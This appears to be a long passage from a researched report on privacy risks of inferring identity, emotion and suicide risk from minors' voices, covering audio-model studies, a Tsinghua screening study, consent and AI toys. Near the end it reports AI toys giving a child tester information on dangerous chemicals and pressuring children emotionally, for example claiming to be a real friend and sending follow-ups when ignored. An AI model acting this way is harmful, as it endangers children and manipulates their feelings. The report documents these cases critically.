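Three pupils are left. The multiplication assumes that the attributes are unrelated, for example that boys are as likely as girls to have a Polish accent. If mistakes in the guesses are also unrelated, the chance that all four guesses are right is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80, or about 35 per cent. Each of the three pupils then has about a 12 per cent chance of being the speaker, up from 0.1 per cent before the parent started.

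That's still a poor basis for accusing anyone, but the parent may know which of the three uses the app, or may have heard one of them speak. The remaining 65 per cent doesn't protect the pupils much, because if one of the guesses is wrong, the parent may settle on a boy who didn't send the message.

### Who else is in the room

The fourth guess in that table came from another voice in the recording. People whose speech a microphone picks up by accident are called bystanders. They usually have not given consent and may not know that a recording exists. In a family home, many of them will be minors.

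Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, measured how much audio language models pick up from bystanders. In half of the 200 test recordings, pairs of adults read scripts for settings such as a coffee shop, a waiting room or a shared living area. One of each pair speaks to the device while the other talks in the background, sometimes about travel plans or health. For the other half, the researchers mixed a quieter second voice into recordings of meetings. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions with five options, including a version of "I don't know".

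Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 97 per cent of the questions about the main speaker and 66 per cent of those about the bystander. The researchers then described the main speaker to the model and told it to ignore everybody else, which made "I don't know" the right answer to any question about the bystander. Gemini gave that answer 59 per cent of the time, and Kimi-Audio, an open model, gave it 31 per cent of the time. The older approach of using separate programs did little to protect the bystander, even with a step that tried to isolate the main speaker's voice before transcription, because it still answered half of the bystander questions correctly.

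An app can store background sound even if it never analyses it. When Wang, Liu and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro whether anyone else was speaking, it detected the background speech in 91.5 per cent of cases. On recordings with a child in the background, it detected the child in 84.5 per cent. *FeatureSense* (2025), which deals with always-listening devices, notes that background noise can also reveal a person's location or activities.

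In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to infer 12 attributes from such sounds, including habits, occupation and marital status. In their system, a language model generates short follow-up questions for an audio language model and evaluates the answers. The system beat audio language models working alone by 10 to 41 per cent. Part of the test material is television drama, where a writer chose the character's job and a sound designer may have chosen noises to suit it, so recordings from real homes are probably harder to interpret. The researchers also list ways an attacker could obtain audio, from hidden microphones and malware to recordings that people post themselves. A homework app doesn't need these methods, because the pupil sends it the recording.

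### From adults to minors

The evidence on identity carries over best to children, because Safavi and colleagues and Shetty and colleagues tested children directly. The evidence on bystanders should carry over too, since whether a microphone picks up a father's phone call depends on the room and hardly at all on the age of the person making the recording. Zhan and colleagues tested only adult volunteers, though, so it's less certain how well a model would understand a little brother shouting in the background.

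The results on inferring personal attributes may not hold for children, since the lecturers and celebrities were overwhelmingly adults. Boys' and girls' voices are much more alike before puberty, so software is unlikely to identify the gender of seven-year-olds with 93 per cent accuracy. The adult figure is a better guide for a 15-year-old boy whose voice has broken, but applying it to him is still a guess. Income and profession mean little for a schoolchild, so a company would more likely try to infer the family's circumstances, though no result here shows that it could do so from a child's voice. Software can also estimate a speaker's age, which matters for deciding whose consent an app needs.

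Combining attributes can put minors at risk regardless of the exact accuracy of each inference. Schools already group children by age and place, so a stranger who knows which school a message came from starts with 1,000 candidates instead of millions.

### Recordings kept for decades

The children's recordings that Safavi and colleagues used come from a collection described in 2000. About 1,100 pupils near Portland, Oregon, from kindergarten to tenth grade, recorded words and sentences for it. In 2025, Shetty and colleagues used the same recordings to train a type of neural network introduced in 2020. The youngest pupils are now in their thirties. Neither parents nor researchers in 2000 could have said what software would be able to do with the recordings twenty-five years later, though none of this suggests that anyone harmed the pupils.

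New methods can extract more information about a speaker from existing recordings. When Wang, Lin and colleagues told Qwen3-Omni-Flash to reason step by step, its accuracy in identifying accents rose by 22 points, to about four and a half times what it had been. Other models got worse with the same instruction, and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 23.5 points in estimating speakers' weight.

Progress from one model to the next is uneven as well. On the HearSay clips, Gemini-2.5-Pro was right in about 13 per cent of its answers on education and 64 per cent on income. On the smaller set, Gemini-3-Pro scored 42 per cent on education and 46 per cent on income. The two tests used different prompts and clips, so the comparison is rough. Refusal rates changed more clearly, falling from 29 to 4 per cent on education and from 46 to 3 per cent on income. A stored recording can be given to any future model, so refusals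 protect it only if those models refuse too.

Later software can only find information that a recording contains. If a voice carries no trace of income, for example, no model can detect it. But nobody yet knows how much a voice reveals about health. Suppose researchers in 2050 compare the teenage voices of people who did and didn't develop some illness in middle age, and find a difference. Anyone who still has a voice message that a 39-year-old sent at 15, with a name attached, could then learn something about the sender that the sender couldn't have known at the time.

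## Judging a teenager's mental health from speech

A company that keeps the message "No, it's fine, I'll do it myself" could use it to make a claim about how the pupil felt that evening, how they felt over the past fortnight, or their health. Sadness on a single evening is a passing emotion, but if it recurs on most days for two weeks it is a symptom, which can come from depression, grief or lack of sleep. A clinician should diagnose depression only after asking about several symptoms, how long they have lasted and how much they disrupt the person's life.

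The same recording can serve for all three. One program might label the six-second clip "sad", another might count slow speech and long pauses as signs of low mood, and a third might output "depressed". The measurements overlap heavily. Rodrigo and Duñabeitia list pitch, jitter and pauses as markers of stress and major depression, but also of Parkinson's disease and dementia, so no one can tell from a long pause alone which of these is present. They add that clinicians don't yet formally use such markers. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Adolescent Suicidal Risk from Multi-task-based Speech*, classified teenagers' suicide risk using features from Emotion2Vec, a network built to recognise emotion. The purpose can also affect whether the analysis is legal, since the EU bans inferring emotions in schools except for medical reasons.

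In the main studies of teenagers' voices, suicide risk means a positive result on a structured interview about suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts in the past month. It is not quite an emotion, a symptom or a diagnosis.

### The Tsinghua study

The most detailed of these studies is *Integrating speech biomarkers and large language models for adolescent suicide risk detection* (June 2026), from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Lei, Cui and colleagues first recorded 1,223 pupils aged 10 to 18 from 47 schools in Yunfu, a city in southern China. Each pupil sat in a soundproof room with an interviewer and did ten speaking tasks, such as naming animals, reading a fable aloud and describing a face. In the self-introduction task, the interviewer asked pupils how they would describe themselves.

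Trained interviewers also took the pupils through the suicide section of the MINI-KID, a standard psychiatric interview for young people. The software had to reproduce each pupil's result, which was "at risk" for 653 of them (53.4 per cent).

The software uses Whisper's encoder to convert the sound into vectors and a language model to convert a transcript into vectors. A small classifier then uses both sets to output "risk" or "no risk". The table shows the results for the self-introduction. Its middle three figures are averages over five training runs.

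| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard set of 88 acoustic features | 0.537 |
| Transcript only | 0.684 |
| Sound only | 0.720 |
| Sound and transcript | 0.755 |
| Vote among three systems that use both | 0.808 |

Answering "at risk" every time would have given an accuracy of 0.534. Calling every girl at risk and every boy safe would have given 0.58, because girls made up 72 per cent of the at-risk group and 57 per cent of the others. The 88 features did worse than that, but the neural networks did much better. When all the pupils read the same fable, so that their choice of words couldn't show who was at risk, the sound alone gave an accuracy of 0.636. Lei and colleagues found similar accuracy across age groups and between boys and girls, so the software probably wasn't just identifying older girls.

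The result was weaker when the software was trained to predict the pupils' own answers to a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts in the past week. The best single system scored 0.703 and the vote scored 0.759, while always answering "no" would have scored 0.596.

The published accuracies fit a test set of 120 pupils, so an accuracy of 0.808 would mean 97 correct answers. With so few pupils, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.87. The vote also combined the three systems whose best runs scored highest in the published results. If the researchers chose them for that reason, the combined score is somewhat inflated.

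Other work on pupils from Yunfu gives a wider range of results. Cui, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection Using Whisper and Large Language Models*, scored 0.807 with an earlier version of the method, tested on 119 pupils. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM*, trained an audio language model on the same 1,223 participants and scored only 0.667 on the self-introduction. Their model did best on a question about coping with distress, where it scored 0.758, compared with 0.682 for Lei and colleagues. It is therefore too early to say that one question is especially revealing.

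Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The 1st SpeechWellness Challenge*, ran a competition with recordings of 600 of the city's adolescents, half of them at risk. The tasks didn't include the self-introduction, and the organisers had altered the voices to hide the speakers' identities. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best of 186 entries scored 0.74. Nearly a third of the entries failed to beat a simple program that scored 0.51. The test set had only about 100 pupils, so the winning score was probably due in part to luck.

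### Pupils who tell nobody

A questionnaire or an interview works only if the teenager answers honestly, and many don't. *Characterizing Silence* cites research in which 22 per cent of adolescents with suicidal thoughts had told nobody about them. The best argument for building software that could identify these teenagers from their voices is probably that it might get help to someone whom every other method misses.

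The Tsinghua study doesn't test whether software can detect risk that a pupil hides, because everyone in its at-risk group had already disclosed something. Pupils first filled in a mental health questionnaire in the school computer room, and the researchers invited those who reported that they had ever harmed themselves. From these they selected the pupils whose interview or questionnaire answers showed current risk or suicidal thoughts, and they added a control group with neither. A pupil who hid suicidal thoughts throughout would have counted as "no risk", and the software would have been trained on that pupil's speech as an example of no risk.

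Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as forecasts of suicidal behaviour, because the interview relies on what a young person reports at the time.

### The phone app

In the second phase, Lei and colleagues had 460 pupils from 14 schools record the self-introduction on a phone app. Based on the interview, 99 of them, or 21.5 per cent, were at risk. The researchers trained their three systems further on app recordings, and the systems' combined vote had an accuracy of 0.779 and a macro-F1 of 0.719. They describe this as a modest drop from the results in the soundproof room.

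A program that always answered "no risk" would be right for 361 of the 460 pupils, or 78.5 per cent, slightly better than the software's 77.9 per cent. But like the program that labelled every clip "neutral", it would find none of the cases that matter, and its macro-F1 would be only 0.44. The software's macro-F1 of 0.719 shows that it does pick out many of the pupils at risk.

If the test group included the same proportion of pupils at risk as the 460, the two published scores imply that the software flagged about 74 per cent of those at risk and wrongly flagged about 21 per cent of the others. It made slightly more mistakes than a program that always answers "no risk", but that program would flag none of the pupils at risk.

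Some of this success may come from detecting age, since a voice reveals a good deal about how old the speaker is. In the app group, 72 per cent of the pupils at risk were 13 or older, compared with 40 per cent of the others. A rule that flagged everyone aged 13 or over would have a macro-F1 of 0.59 without using any recordings. The reassuring comparison between age groups came from the first phase, where the ages were better matched.

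It is also unclear which pupils were in the test. Lei and colleagues say they divided the first-phase participants 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, with no participant in more than one, but their article gives no such split for the app recordings. The score can't come from a single pass over all 460 pupils, because 358 correct answers would give 0.778 and 359 would give 0.780. It may be an average of several runs or come from a smaller group that the researchers held back. If that group was a tenth of the 460, it would contain only about ten pupils at risk.

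The researchers call this phase external validation, which normally means testing a finished model on new people. But this model was first trained on recordings from the same app, so the result shows that it can adapt to phones. It might score lower at a school that installed it without training it further.

### Screening 1,000 pupils

In both phases, the share of pupils at risk was far higher than a school would expect among all its pupils. Suppose a school screens 1,000 pupils, of whom 5 per cent are at risk. The software flags 80 per cent of the pupils at risk (its recall, called sensitivity in medicine) and clears 80 per cent of the others (its specificity).

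| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The software correctly flags 40 pupils, misses 10 and wrongly flags 190, so only 17 per cent of its 230 flags are correct. The next table shows how that share changes when the same software screens groups with different levels of risk.

| Group | Share at risk | Share of flags that are correct |
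|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua study, first phase | 53.4% | 82% |
| Tsinghua study, app phase | 21.5% | 52% |
| The invented school | 5% | 17% |
| A school with fewer pupils at risk | 1% | 4% |

Lei and colleagues also warn that their model may perform differently in an ordinary school population, because they trained and tested it on groups in which screening had raised the share of at-risk pupils. They want trials in representative schools before anyone uses it routinely.

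How often a flag proves right depends heavily on how common the outcome is in the group being screened. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies of software that uses medical records to predict suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. They also calculated results for software whose flag multiplies a person's odds by ten, compared with four in the invented school. Of the people it flagged in the general population, 0.1 per cent would die by suicide within a year. Of those it flagged among people just treated in hospital for self-harm, 66 per cent would return after harming themselves again.

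Spittal and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment first. This conclusion may not apply to voice software, which looks for current risk rather than predicting a later event. But they also criticise studies in which half the participants are cases, because these make a positive result look far more reliable than it would be in practice. Almost exactly half the participants in the first phase of the Tsinghua study were cases.

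*Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors* reports a real result similar to the invented example. In a Brazilian emergency setting, software that didn't analyse voices identified suicidal thoughts with a sensitivity and specificity of about 78 per cent. Only 36 per cent of the young people it flagged had them, even though such thoughts are probably more common there than in a school.

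A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful if the follow-up is brief and kind. If a counsellor needs half an hour with each pupil, seeing all 1,000 pupils would take 500 hours. Seeing only the 230 flagged pupils would take 115 hours and reach 40 of the 50 at risk. Lei and colleagues propose a similar follow-up, in which trained staff briefly reassess flagged pupils and refer them to a clinician if necessary. They suggest that it may make sense for a school with enough staff to set the software to miss fewer pupils and accept more false alarms.

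Missing those ten pupils is the greater danger if staff treat "no risk" as reassurance. A pupil who has told a friend about wanting to die needs help whatever the software's result. Lei and colleagues say the software's output should never override a disclosure, a worry about someone's behaviour or the school's usual safety procedures.

### Consent, storage and crisis support

All the pupils and their guardians gave informed consent before the Tsinghua researchers collected any data, and pupils in the second phase installed the app only after that. Pupils could withdraw at any time or refuse questions that made them uncomfortable. Because a guardian had to agree, no pupil could take part without an adult at home knowing.

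The app encrypted the recordings and sent them to a central cloud server that only authorised researchers could access. This keeps the files off pupils' phones and lets one team check their quality, but it also puts the voices of 460 young people, 99 of them at risk of suicide, in one place. Lei and colleagues don't state when they will delete the recordings, and they offer to share the study's data on reasonable request.

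Wu and colleagues gave outside teams the altered recordings of 600 adolescents, for use only in the competition. They first used GPT-4o, a commercial model, to check the answers for sensitive personal details. Even a privacy check can therefore involve sharing what a teenager said with another company.

Pupils found to be at risk in the interview received crisis support under local and school policies. This could include a safety plan, a referral to the school's mental health teacher or emergency team, the involvement of teachers and parents, and a psychiatric assessment. Everyone in the study received information about crisis services.

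The interview, not the software, triggered this support. That was safer for the pupils, but it means the study provides no evidence about what happens when an adult acts on a program's flag. For example, none of the pupils whom the software wrongly flagged had to explain themselves to a worried teacher.

Some phone studies act on risk signals as they arrive, though the signals are participants' own answers to questions. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a high score for suicidal thoughts or any report of self-harm triggered an automatic message to the researchers. An investigator contacted the participant within 15 minutes, then contacted the parents if the participant didn't respond within another 15.

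A panel of 24 experts set out how researchers should handle such signals in the *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*. According to *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, about 94 per cent agreed that a study team should contact a participant after a high-risk answer. *SIMON*, a four-week phone study, decided against this and gave participants helpline details instead. It argued that there is no agreed way to determine someone's current risk, and that the team couldn't watch the data continuously because phones uploaded it only over Wi-Fi. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* points out that participants may stop reporting self-harm if every report leads to a call.

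### Confidentiality and the duty to act

Confidentiality helps keep teenagers safe because it makes them more willing to talk. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Have a Conversation With Your Patient About Suicide Risk* calls it a key tenet of adolescent care, but adds that clinicians must make a report when they discover that someone is a danger to themselves or others. *A Matter of Trust* describes clinicians who were repeatedly unsure when to break a young patient's confidence, including over suicidal thoughts.

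Software makes the judgment harder. A teenager who tells a doctor about suicidal thoughts has chosen whom to tell, whereas the pupil who sent a message about homework has not chosen to tell anyone about such thoughts. In the invented school, a flagged pupil also has an 83 per cent chance of not being at risk, so a flag does not establish that the pupil is in danger. It gives staff enough reason to ask the pupil privately, but probably not enough to telephone the parents. If the pupil then describes a plan, the ordinary rules for a disclosure apply.

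One objection is that the pupil may deny everything and then attempt suicide, and a parent would reasonably ask why the school hadn't told them about the warning. Fear of this could push staff to pass on every flag, including the 190 false ones. A company that analyses messages sent at 11 at night has a similar problem if nobody is on duty to act on a warning until morning, so it should arrange for someone to respond before it switches the software on.

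For *No prediction without prevention*, Kohrt, Wahid and colleagues (2025) interviewed 241 people in Brazil, Nepal, Nigeria and the United Kingdom about a questionnaire that estimates a teenager's risk of future depression. Forty-three participants said that telling families about a high risk without offering any help could do more harm than leaving them unaware of it. Health workers and policymakers in all four countries said they had no proven prevention services to offer.

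### Who should learn of a positive result

Kohrt and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about who should see the result. Most wanted the teenager to have it. Some adults in every country feared that hearing "high risk" could itself bring on depression, and seven adolescents in Nepal wanted only parents and teachers to know, hoping the adults would treat them better. Nineteen people in Nigeria expected parents to become kinder, but three in Nepal thought parents might view the child more negatively.

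Many participants also mistook the questionnaire for a test of whether a teenager was already depressed. If adults can confuse risk with illness just after hearing an explanation, a teacher who sees only the word "high" on a screen probably will too.

Teenagers who have had suicidal thoughts tend to want adults to ask about them, but care a lot about who hears the answer. For *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, Danzo, Abler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 such patients aged 12 to 18 in the US state of Washington. Nearly all were comfortable with doctors' questions about suicide or thought them important. They were afraid that their parents would be angry, upset or dismissive, and that they themselves would lose control over what happened next. Some said these fears made them answer less honestly.

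The teenagers wanted doctors to explain the rules of confidentiality beforehand, ask the questions without parents in the room and offer a choice of treatments. They also wanted help deciding whether a parent could support them or another trusted adult should, partly because a parent can be part of the problem.

These preferences suggest that one trained person should see a flag first and talk to the teenager alone. If the risk is real, the two of them then work out which adult to involve, unless the danger is too immediate to wait. Teachers in general don't need to see the flag. *Emotional connectedness and adolescent help-seeking behavior for mental health problems* finds that school staff pass on information about pupils, which damages trust and discourages pupils from seeking help.

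Clinicians and young patients have also discussed software that classifies suicide risk from health records rather than voices. In *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 45 clinicians at two US institutions and interviewed eight, along with nine young patients and one caregiver. The clinicians, the patients and the caregiver were interested in the software, but only under certain conditions.

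Clinicians hoped that the software would find patients whom current questionnaires miss, but 22 of the 45 saw its ethics as an obstacle. In the interviews, they worried about wrong classifications, confidentiality and a shortage of care for the people it flagged. One feared becoming responsible for patients who weren't in the room and might be impossible to reach. A paediatrician preferred false alarms to missed cases, but warned that people start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

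The young patients thought a flag could help someone who was too afraid to ask for care. They doubted that software could recognise an immediate crisis from medical records, which leave out most of what is happening in a person's life. A recent voice message might fill part of that gap, but it is more private than the records. Patients and the caregiver wanted explicit consent, and one participant asked whether companies could buy the data. Another said that a doctor who spent an appointment for a twisted ankle asking about depression would seem not to be listening.

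Dayal and colleagues describe these patients as youth, but their average age was 22.8, so the interviews are weak evidence of what a 15-year-old would accept. Danzo and colleagues recruited participants of the right age, but those under 18 needed a parent's permission to take part. Teenagers who hide suicidal thoughts from their parents may therefore have stayed away, and they would have the most to lose if software revealed those thoughts.

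## Why emotion inference can harm privacy, and when it can protect a child

Most of what a voice reveals is less serious than suicidal thoughts. The 15-year-old who sent the homework message wanted to hide an embarrassment, and few people would say a teacher or an advertiser had any right to know about it. People tend to confuse four objections to emotion inference. Speakers may lose control over what they disclose, information may leave the setting in which they spoke, someone may exploit their mood, and people who feel observed may censor themselves. A measure that addresses one of these problems can worsen another. If the app tells pupils that software judges their tone, they gain some control, but they also have a reason to watch how they speak.

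### Giving away a feeling by accident

People normally decide whom to tell about their feelings, and the pupil made that decision by saying "No, it's fine". People can control their words much more easily than their tone. Software can turn that tone into a written statement, such as "angry, 61 per cent", for somebody else to read. If these three claims are true, the app overrides the pupil's choice even if no recording ever leaks.

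There can hardly be a general right that others not notice a feeling. A mother can often tell from two words on the phone that something is wrong, and she hasn't violated anybody's privacy. A narrower objection still applies to companies that infer emotion from recordings. The mother can ask what happened and will forget most such calls, whereas a company can keep the emotion label for years and search for every pupil who sounded angry in March.

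Engineers who try to protect privacy have mostly overlooked the emotion label that the software produces. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviewed 62 papers that proposed technical remedies for software that infers emotion from faces, voices or body signals. In 39 of them, the researchers called the input sensitive, but only six papers considered the inferred emotion itself. About a third treated privacy as data security. A frequent remedy was federated learning, which trains a shared model on users' own devices so that recordings needn't go to a central server, but the homework app could use this method and still show a teacher the label "angry".

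The imbalance exists partly because the reviewers looked for papers with a technical fix, and it is easier to encrypt a recording than to stop a head teacher from reading an emotion label. Nazanin Andalibi, a co-author who has also studied how people feel about being the subjects of such software, concludes with her colleagues that technical measures alone probably can't solve the problem, because the inference is itself part of the harm. Only two of the 62 papers tried to prevent software from inferring emotions at all.

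### Moving a remark out of its setting

Chowdhary and colleagues recommend thinking about privacy in terms of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting the information comes from. Whether it fits depends on who sends the information, whom it is about, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

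The pupil sent a remark about homework to an app to get help. If the app passes "angry" to the form teacher, both the recipient and the kind of information have changed. If it sells the label to an advertiser, the terms of sharing have changed too. The argument's premises are that the pupil relied on the norms of tutoring when speaking and that the new flow of information breaks them. The argument holds even if the feeling isn't secret. A pupil who has told three friends about being furious can still object when the head of year finds out from a dashboard.

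Critics can reply that old norms are a poor guide to new technology, since nobody had settled norms for talking toys. Banning every new flow of information would also stop a tutor from telling a school's safeguarding lead that a pupil had talked about dying. Nissenbaum's answer is to ask whether the new flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. That test would rule out an advertisement for trainers but might allow a warning to a counsellor. But it works only if people agree on what the setting is for, and parents and teachers may well disagree about whether a school should concern itself with pupils' moods.

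### Exploiting a mood

Tired or lonely people sometimes agree to things they would otherwise refuse. A company that can infer a customer's mood can time an offer for when the customer is tired or lonely, and may profit from doing so. The customer doesn't know why the offer came when it did and so can't guard against it. Chowdhary and colleagues cite an argument that such influence would threaten people's dignity even if the inferences were accurate and unbiased, and note that participants in a 2020 study by Andalibi and Justin Buss shared the concern.

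Taking someone's mood into account when influencing them isn't wrong in itself. A good teacher waits until an upset pupil has calmed down before discussing a bad mark. The objection to a company's influence has to be about whose interests it serves and whether the company could explain it openly to the customer.

Unreliable emotion labels can still be exploited, because a seller can tolerate many more mistakes than a doctor can. Suppose 200 of an app's 1,000 teenage users feel low one evening, and its software flags 60 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the rest. It flags 120 low users and 160 others, so most flags are wrong. Yet 43 per cent of the flagged users feel low, compared with 20 per cent of all users. If the seller has an offer that works best on unhappy teenagers, sending it only to flagged users reaches more than twice as many of them per message as sending it to everyone, and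 each wrong flag wastes one message.

### Watching one's tone

People tend to control their tone when they know someone is judging it. A pupil who has to sound cheerful while asking for help must give some attention to the performance, and may stop asking if they can't keep it up. Adults then lose the signs of distress they most need. The nearest evidence is about answering questions rather than tone of voice, and comes from interviews by Danzo and colleagues, in which some teenagers said they answered doctors less honestly because they feared what their parents would do.

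Everyone adjusts their tone to an audience, and learning to do so is part of growing up. A pupil who speaks politely to a grandmother has arguably lost no freedom worth protecting. Emotion inference may differ in how often it makes children adjust their tone. Most children get a rest from their audience at home or with friends, and a device in the bedroom that infers emotion could take that rest away.

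If a company told no one about the software, the pupil would not self-censor, but only because the company had removed all the pupil's control over what it learned.

### What is different about minors

Emotional AI Lab's *Empathic technologies* summarises work on children by Andrew McStay and Gilad Rosner, including a 2025 report for Canada's privacy commissioner. They consider children especially vulnerable because their emotional skills are still developing, they don't know what data a device collects, and they are easier to manipulate.

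Minors also depend on the adults who are likely to see the results. An adult can delete a mood-tracking app they dislike, but a 15-year-old usually can't change school to avoid being monitored. The parent who reads the dashboard may also control the pupil's phone, pocket money and permission to go out, so a label that would matter little to a stranger can lead to an argument at home.

Children's dependence on adults is also a reason to infer their emotions. A three-year-old can't call a helpline or explain what is wrong, so an adult has to notice. Few people would defend a toddler's right to hide sadness from a parent, but the case for confidentiality grows stronger with age, and many would defend that right for a teenager.

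A teenager's identity is also still forming. A sullen 14-year-old may be trying out a way of behaving, and adults who have seen software label the teenager "hostile" may make that behavior harder to stop. The pupil might even come to believe the label. This fear is plausible, though a label from software need not affect a pupil more than the same word from a teacher.

The third difference is that a company can keep a record of a child's mood long after the mood has passed. If the homework app keeps the label for ten years, a 15-year-old's anger about homework will still be on file at 25. As an adult, that person can object, but only after finding out that the record exists.

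### What parents and teenagers want

In a 2019–2020 project, McStay and Rosner surveyed 1,000 UK parents and ran focus groups. They asked what would make parents trust toys and home assistants that respond to emotion, and how product design could give families more say. The project predates today's chatbot toys, so recent polls are a better guide to current attitudes.

In January 2026, Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews children's media, reported that nearly half of the parents it polled had bought or considered an AI toy. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that 83 per cent were concerned about data collection and 42 per cent wanted the toy to save nothing. Another 27 per cent accepted storage if parents could view and delete the data, and 19 per cent accepted it only if the data stayed on the device. Only 22 per cent wanted the toy to be a companion, while 70 per cent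 thought it very or extremely important that it help the child learn.

The poll covered data in general, so it doesn't show how many parents would object to emotion inference. Its questions also treated a parent's access as a safeguard. That makes sense for a five-year-old's toy, but a teenager might want to keep the data from a parent more than from anyone else. Comparable figures from teenagers are hard to find. Danzo and colleagues' interviews suggest that many would accept questions about their feelings but would want a say in who hears the answers.

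### A talking toy

Miko 3 is a robot for children aged 5 to 10. Under Miko's *Privacy policy* (2026), the company may collect a user's "face, voice and emotional states" to log users in securely and improve the experience. The robot listens for the words "Hey, Miko" and keeps recording for ten seconds after the child stops talking, so it may record other people. The policy makes the owner responsible for warning visitors where the law requires it.

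Miko promises to delete the audio as soon as software has transcribed it, and to destroy biometric data within three years of the last use. If a child last plays with the robot at 9, the company could keep the child's biometric data until the child is 12. Miko states on its website that it stores no facial recognition data, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that allows it to collect faces and keep biometric data for years.

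An undated brochure from Miko lists emotion detection among the functions of the robot's camera, not its microphone, and advertises that the robot "remembers the child's moods". If that is accurate, deleting the audio would not delete the record of the child's moods. In an older example, the maker of a robot called Moxie deleted images of the child but kept "Facial Expression Datapoints" made from them, without recording which user they belonged to, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*.

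In a letter to the toy maker Miko, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote that their staff had examined the network traffic of a Miko 3 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The staff found that anyone could download what appeared to be all the toy's spoken replies, from thousands of conversations with children. The files held only the toy's side, but a reply such as "I'm sorry your parents are arguing" would reveal much of what the child had said. TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up* reports that Miko said customer data had not been publicly accessible. Both accounts could be true if the company doesn't count its toy's replies as customer data. The same article cites a report that Bondu, another toy maker, had exposed more than 50,000 chat transcripts.

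The senators also asked Miko what data it meant by "emotional states". Miko updated its policy about seven weeks later, but the policy still contains the phrase.

Phone apps that come with toys raise a separate problem. TechRadar's *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* reports that in 2026 the security publication Cybernews checked ten Android apps for children's robots and AI toys, including Miko's. All ten asked for precise location, which they need to find the toy by Bluetooth. Six asked for the microphone and five for the camera. Seven contained third-party trackers, mostly for crash reports and usage statistics, but two had advertising and profiling trackers and one, Loona, had a location tracker. The check established what the apps could collect, but not whether any tracker received a child's voice or mood.

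The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, and then interviewed each child and a parent. When a three-year-old told the toy "I'm sad", it misread the emotion and replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." When a five-year-old said "I love you", it responded with a reminder to follow the guidelines.

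The toy had misheard the words "I'm sad". This was a speech recognition failure, so it isn't evidence about software that judges tone, but it did leave a sad child without comfort. The researchers worry that children may confide in such toys instead of in adults and get help from neither. The study observed only 14 first meetings with a toy, so it can't show whether that happens over months. Most of the parents and educators in the study also expected benefits, especially for children's communication skills.

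Common Sense Media's staff tested the AI toys Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. They list analysis of emotional tone among the data AI toys collect, and they found that the toys' reports to parents about a child's development and feelings were unreliable. They also saw some protective behavior. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old made several statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and alerted the parent account. But in the next exchange, it gave information about dangerous household chemicals and sent no alert.

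The testers also found toys that encouraged attachment. Bondu told one tester "I'm real as your friend" and sent several follow-up messages when ignored. The senators' letter cites a consumer group's finding that Miko sometimes expressed disappointment, and even shook, when a user had to leave. Such behavior puts pressure on a child's feelings. The fear is that a toy could infer a low mood and use it to time that pressure, but none of these tests showed a toy doing so.

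Campaigners and experts have wider fears. Fairplay, in *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), warns families against toys designed to talk like a trusted friend. In *The Trojan Teddy Bear*, Rosalsky (2026) reports that a child-development expert sees real promise in the technology but thinks it could displace children's relationships with people.

### A classroom tool

A tool that infers emotions could show a teacher which pupils are struggling or bored. McStay describes hopes that such tools will personalise lessons and help pupils learn social and emotional skills. He also finds that schools' wide freedom to decide how they teach conflicts with parents' claim to a choice about data on their children. Some laws already restrict such tools.

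In a 2022 paper that Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed, Anderson Augusma proposed measuring the engagement of a class as a whole, to avoid monitoring individual pupils. The software uses signals such as how much people are speaking, without tracking who speaks or what they say. This would answer much of the first objection, since "the class is restless" reveals little about any one pupil.

The protection depends on the software using signals from the whole room. A cheaper product might score each pupil and display only the average. Suppose 30 pupils have an average arousal score of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, one of them leaves, and the average falls to 2.9. If nobody else's score has changed, the pupil who left had a score of 30 × 3.0 − 29 × 2.9, or 5.9. A teacher probably wouldn't do this calculation, but a company that stores the averages and the attendance register could.

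Few test results support the design claims. Only one of the 62 papers in the review included a user study, and its participants were drivers, so none of the remedies for classrooms came with evidence of how pupils reacted. It is therefore still conjecture that pupils speak less in a monitored class, or that a school would use the scores to judge its teachers, although a head teacher who could see which classes were restless would surely be tempted to. Accuracy on schoolchildren's unprompted speech is also modest, as the recordings of German pupils with a robot showed.

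### A voice companion for a teenager

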